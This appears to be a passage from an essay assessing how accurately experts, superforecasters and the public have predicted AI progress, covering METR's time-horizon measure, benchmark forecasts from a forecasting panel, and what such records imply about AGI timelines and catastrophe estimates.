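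The forecast for public concern about technology was more than three times too high. Respondents underestimated revenue the most, by almost half. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct one, multiplied by the fastest growth rate that respondents commonly assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. Yet half of the respondents thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

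Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Answering 50% every time would have given a slightly better average Brier score than the median respondent's (0.250 against 0.258). OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that question.

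Epoch AI then compared people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

The comparison can't show how someone with a date of 2100 would have done, because nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040 and most of the "long timelines" group gave dates in the 2030s. A person can also have a late date without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. Epoch AI's example is Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who argues that AGI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, whose median was around 2031 at the time, differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. If both had forecast the same scores for 2025, the results could not have favoured either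 timeline.

### A forecast of 3.4 hours

LEAP asks about METR's 80% time horizon, a measure that many people use to predict AGI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives each AI model the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 80% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 80%. AI systems usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

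The curve has roughly this form, where t is the length of the task, H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply the curve falls:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)ᵇ)

An imaginary model with H = 16 hours and b = 0.85 has an 80% chance of success on tasks that take about 3.1 hours. Its horizon is therefore about 3 hours at 80% reliability and 16 hours at 50%, and headlines usually give the 50% figure.

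When LEAP's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast the longest that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That result already exceeded the public's median forecast and covered 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by the end of the year. A few panellists may have answered after seeing it, which would make the forecasts look better than they were.

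METR added no models to its tracker over the next three months, so in mid-August the latest value was still 3 hours 6 minutes. That doesn't mean AI had stopped improving, because METR has limited staff, skips some models and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam cites estimates for newer models, based on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, that work out to 80% horizons of roughly six to nine hours. If METR had measured anything close to that, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would be far too low.

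METR has since changed the test. On 20 November 2026 it published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new version adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. If the institute scores its question with the new tasks, part of any rise above 1.5 hours may come from the change of test.

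The published number is also fairly uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours. LEAP's panellists are predicting the figure METR will publish, so their forecasts on this question can turn out right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with AI.

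Even strong forecasters have had trouble predicting this measure. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she already considered her forecasts much too conservative. METR's uncertainty range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her range for December.

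### Underestimating, and overstating

At the end of 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that its median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

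A comment under the post makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was about three problems too low, and the forecast for 2030 came true about five years early. But one small test is weak support for "substantially", and the institute's better evidence is that the XPT's forecasters had erred in the same direction.

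In February 2026, LEAP reported forecasts of when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the most "bullish" group. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them had expected AI to catch up early for reasons unrelated to skill: the human scores date from 2024, many questions are about weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters most, and so many AI systems take the test that one may eventually pass by luck.

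Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point is sound. The full report included these doubts, but the post shortened them to a remark that the milestone's significance "is debated". The dates were accurate, but a reader would still have come away thinking that superforecasters expected machines to replace them by 2028, when many had predicted only that a particular score would fall.

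### From next year's benchmarks to the end of the century

People who have underestimated AI progress several years in a row have good reason to move their AGI dates earlier. Most of the wrong forecasts of AI abilities above were underestimates, which suggests a shared fault in how people think about AI progress, and that fault probably affects their long-range forecasts too. Near-term progress may also speed up later progress, because if AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, each improvement in coding will make the next one come faster.

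Many forecasters reason this way. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The measure is attractive because it puts very different models on one scale. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that most benchmarks can't support a forecast for 2035 because nobody has yet written tests hard enough for that year's systems.

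In November 2026 new evidence of this kind moved some forecasts by a year or more within days. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who in April had forecast automated coding for mid-2028, wrote that an "intelligence explosion" now seemed to be coming in 2027. But Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so outsiders couldn't check the conclusion, and most of the people who changed their forecasts had not seen the evidence. Naam adds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, can explain much of the acceleration by higher spending and other inputs.

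Starting from 3.1 hours in May 2026, the 80% horizon has to double 5.75 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. At one doubling every four months, the recent pace, that takes until April 2028. At one every seven months, roughly the pace from 2019 to 2025, it takes until September 2029. This is a large disagreement about speed, and one year of results can settle it, but it moves the date by only 17 months. The AGI dates given by LEAP's median expert and by the people at the Summit on Existential Security differ by 17 years. Most of that gap must come from something else, such as disagreement about whether a machine that can do month-long benchmark tasks is anywhere near AGI.

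The evidence on that point is mixed. METR stresses that its tasks are tidier than real work and come with a clear test of success. The people it times are also new to each problem, so they take longer than someone who does the job every day. Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies and finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour. In METR's new tests, AI models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

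Naam's thirtyfold gap in task length looks much smaller as a gap in success rates. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Mythos Preview's rate on METR's three-hour tasks was 80%, less than twice as high. Success on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest difference in reliability becomes a huge difference in task length. Benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work, but AI is improving at real work too, as OpenAI's figure had doubled since March, from 23%.

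Equal distances on METR's chart may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. If that is right, a straight line on METR's chart doesn't show steady progress. Fithian's result is a smaller problem for the chart, because the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular outside the range from two to 30 minutes, and the best models passed that range some time ago.

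The record of short-range forecasts is therefore some evidence about AGI dates, mostly against people who gave late dates because they expected slow progress on benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence against someone like Erdil, who never relied on that expectation.

Correct forecasts of AI progress are very weak evidence about catastrophe. The Mathematical Olympiad result was 3.7 times as probable on the experts' forecast as on the superforecasters' (8.6% against 2.3%), which supports the experts' view of AI progress. It gives much less support to their 3% forecast for extinction, which also depends on what goals AI systems develop, whether an AI could kill everyone and what governments do. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics already agreed with the concerned participants that AI would probably outperform people by 2100, so a sceptic could accept every benchmark result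 so far without changing a 0.12% forecast for catastrophe.

Questions about harm would test a forecaster better. LEAP's panellists have forecast when AI will first cause 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and events could settle that within ten years. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, but these questions at least test beliefs about accidents, misuse and safeguards.

Officials can use forecasts without first deciding whose long-range record to trust. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration. They advise governments to agree in advance on events that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research. An official who doubts that AGI is near can agree to such a trigger because she doesn't expect the event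 to happen soon.

The next large batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, both groups will score badly, the superforecasters more so. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score 0.0001 and the experts 0.0081, and the institute will have learned almost nothing about which group's forecasts for 2100 to believe.
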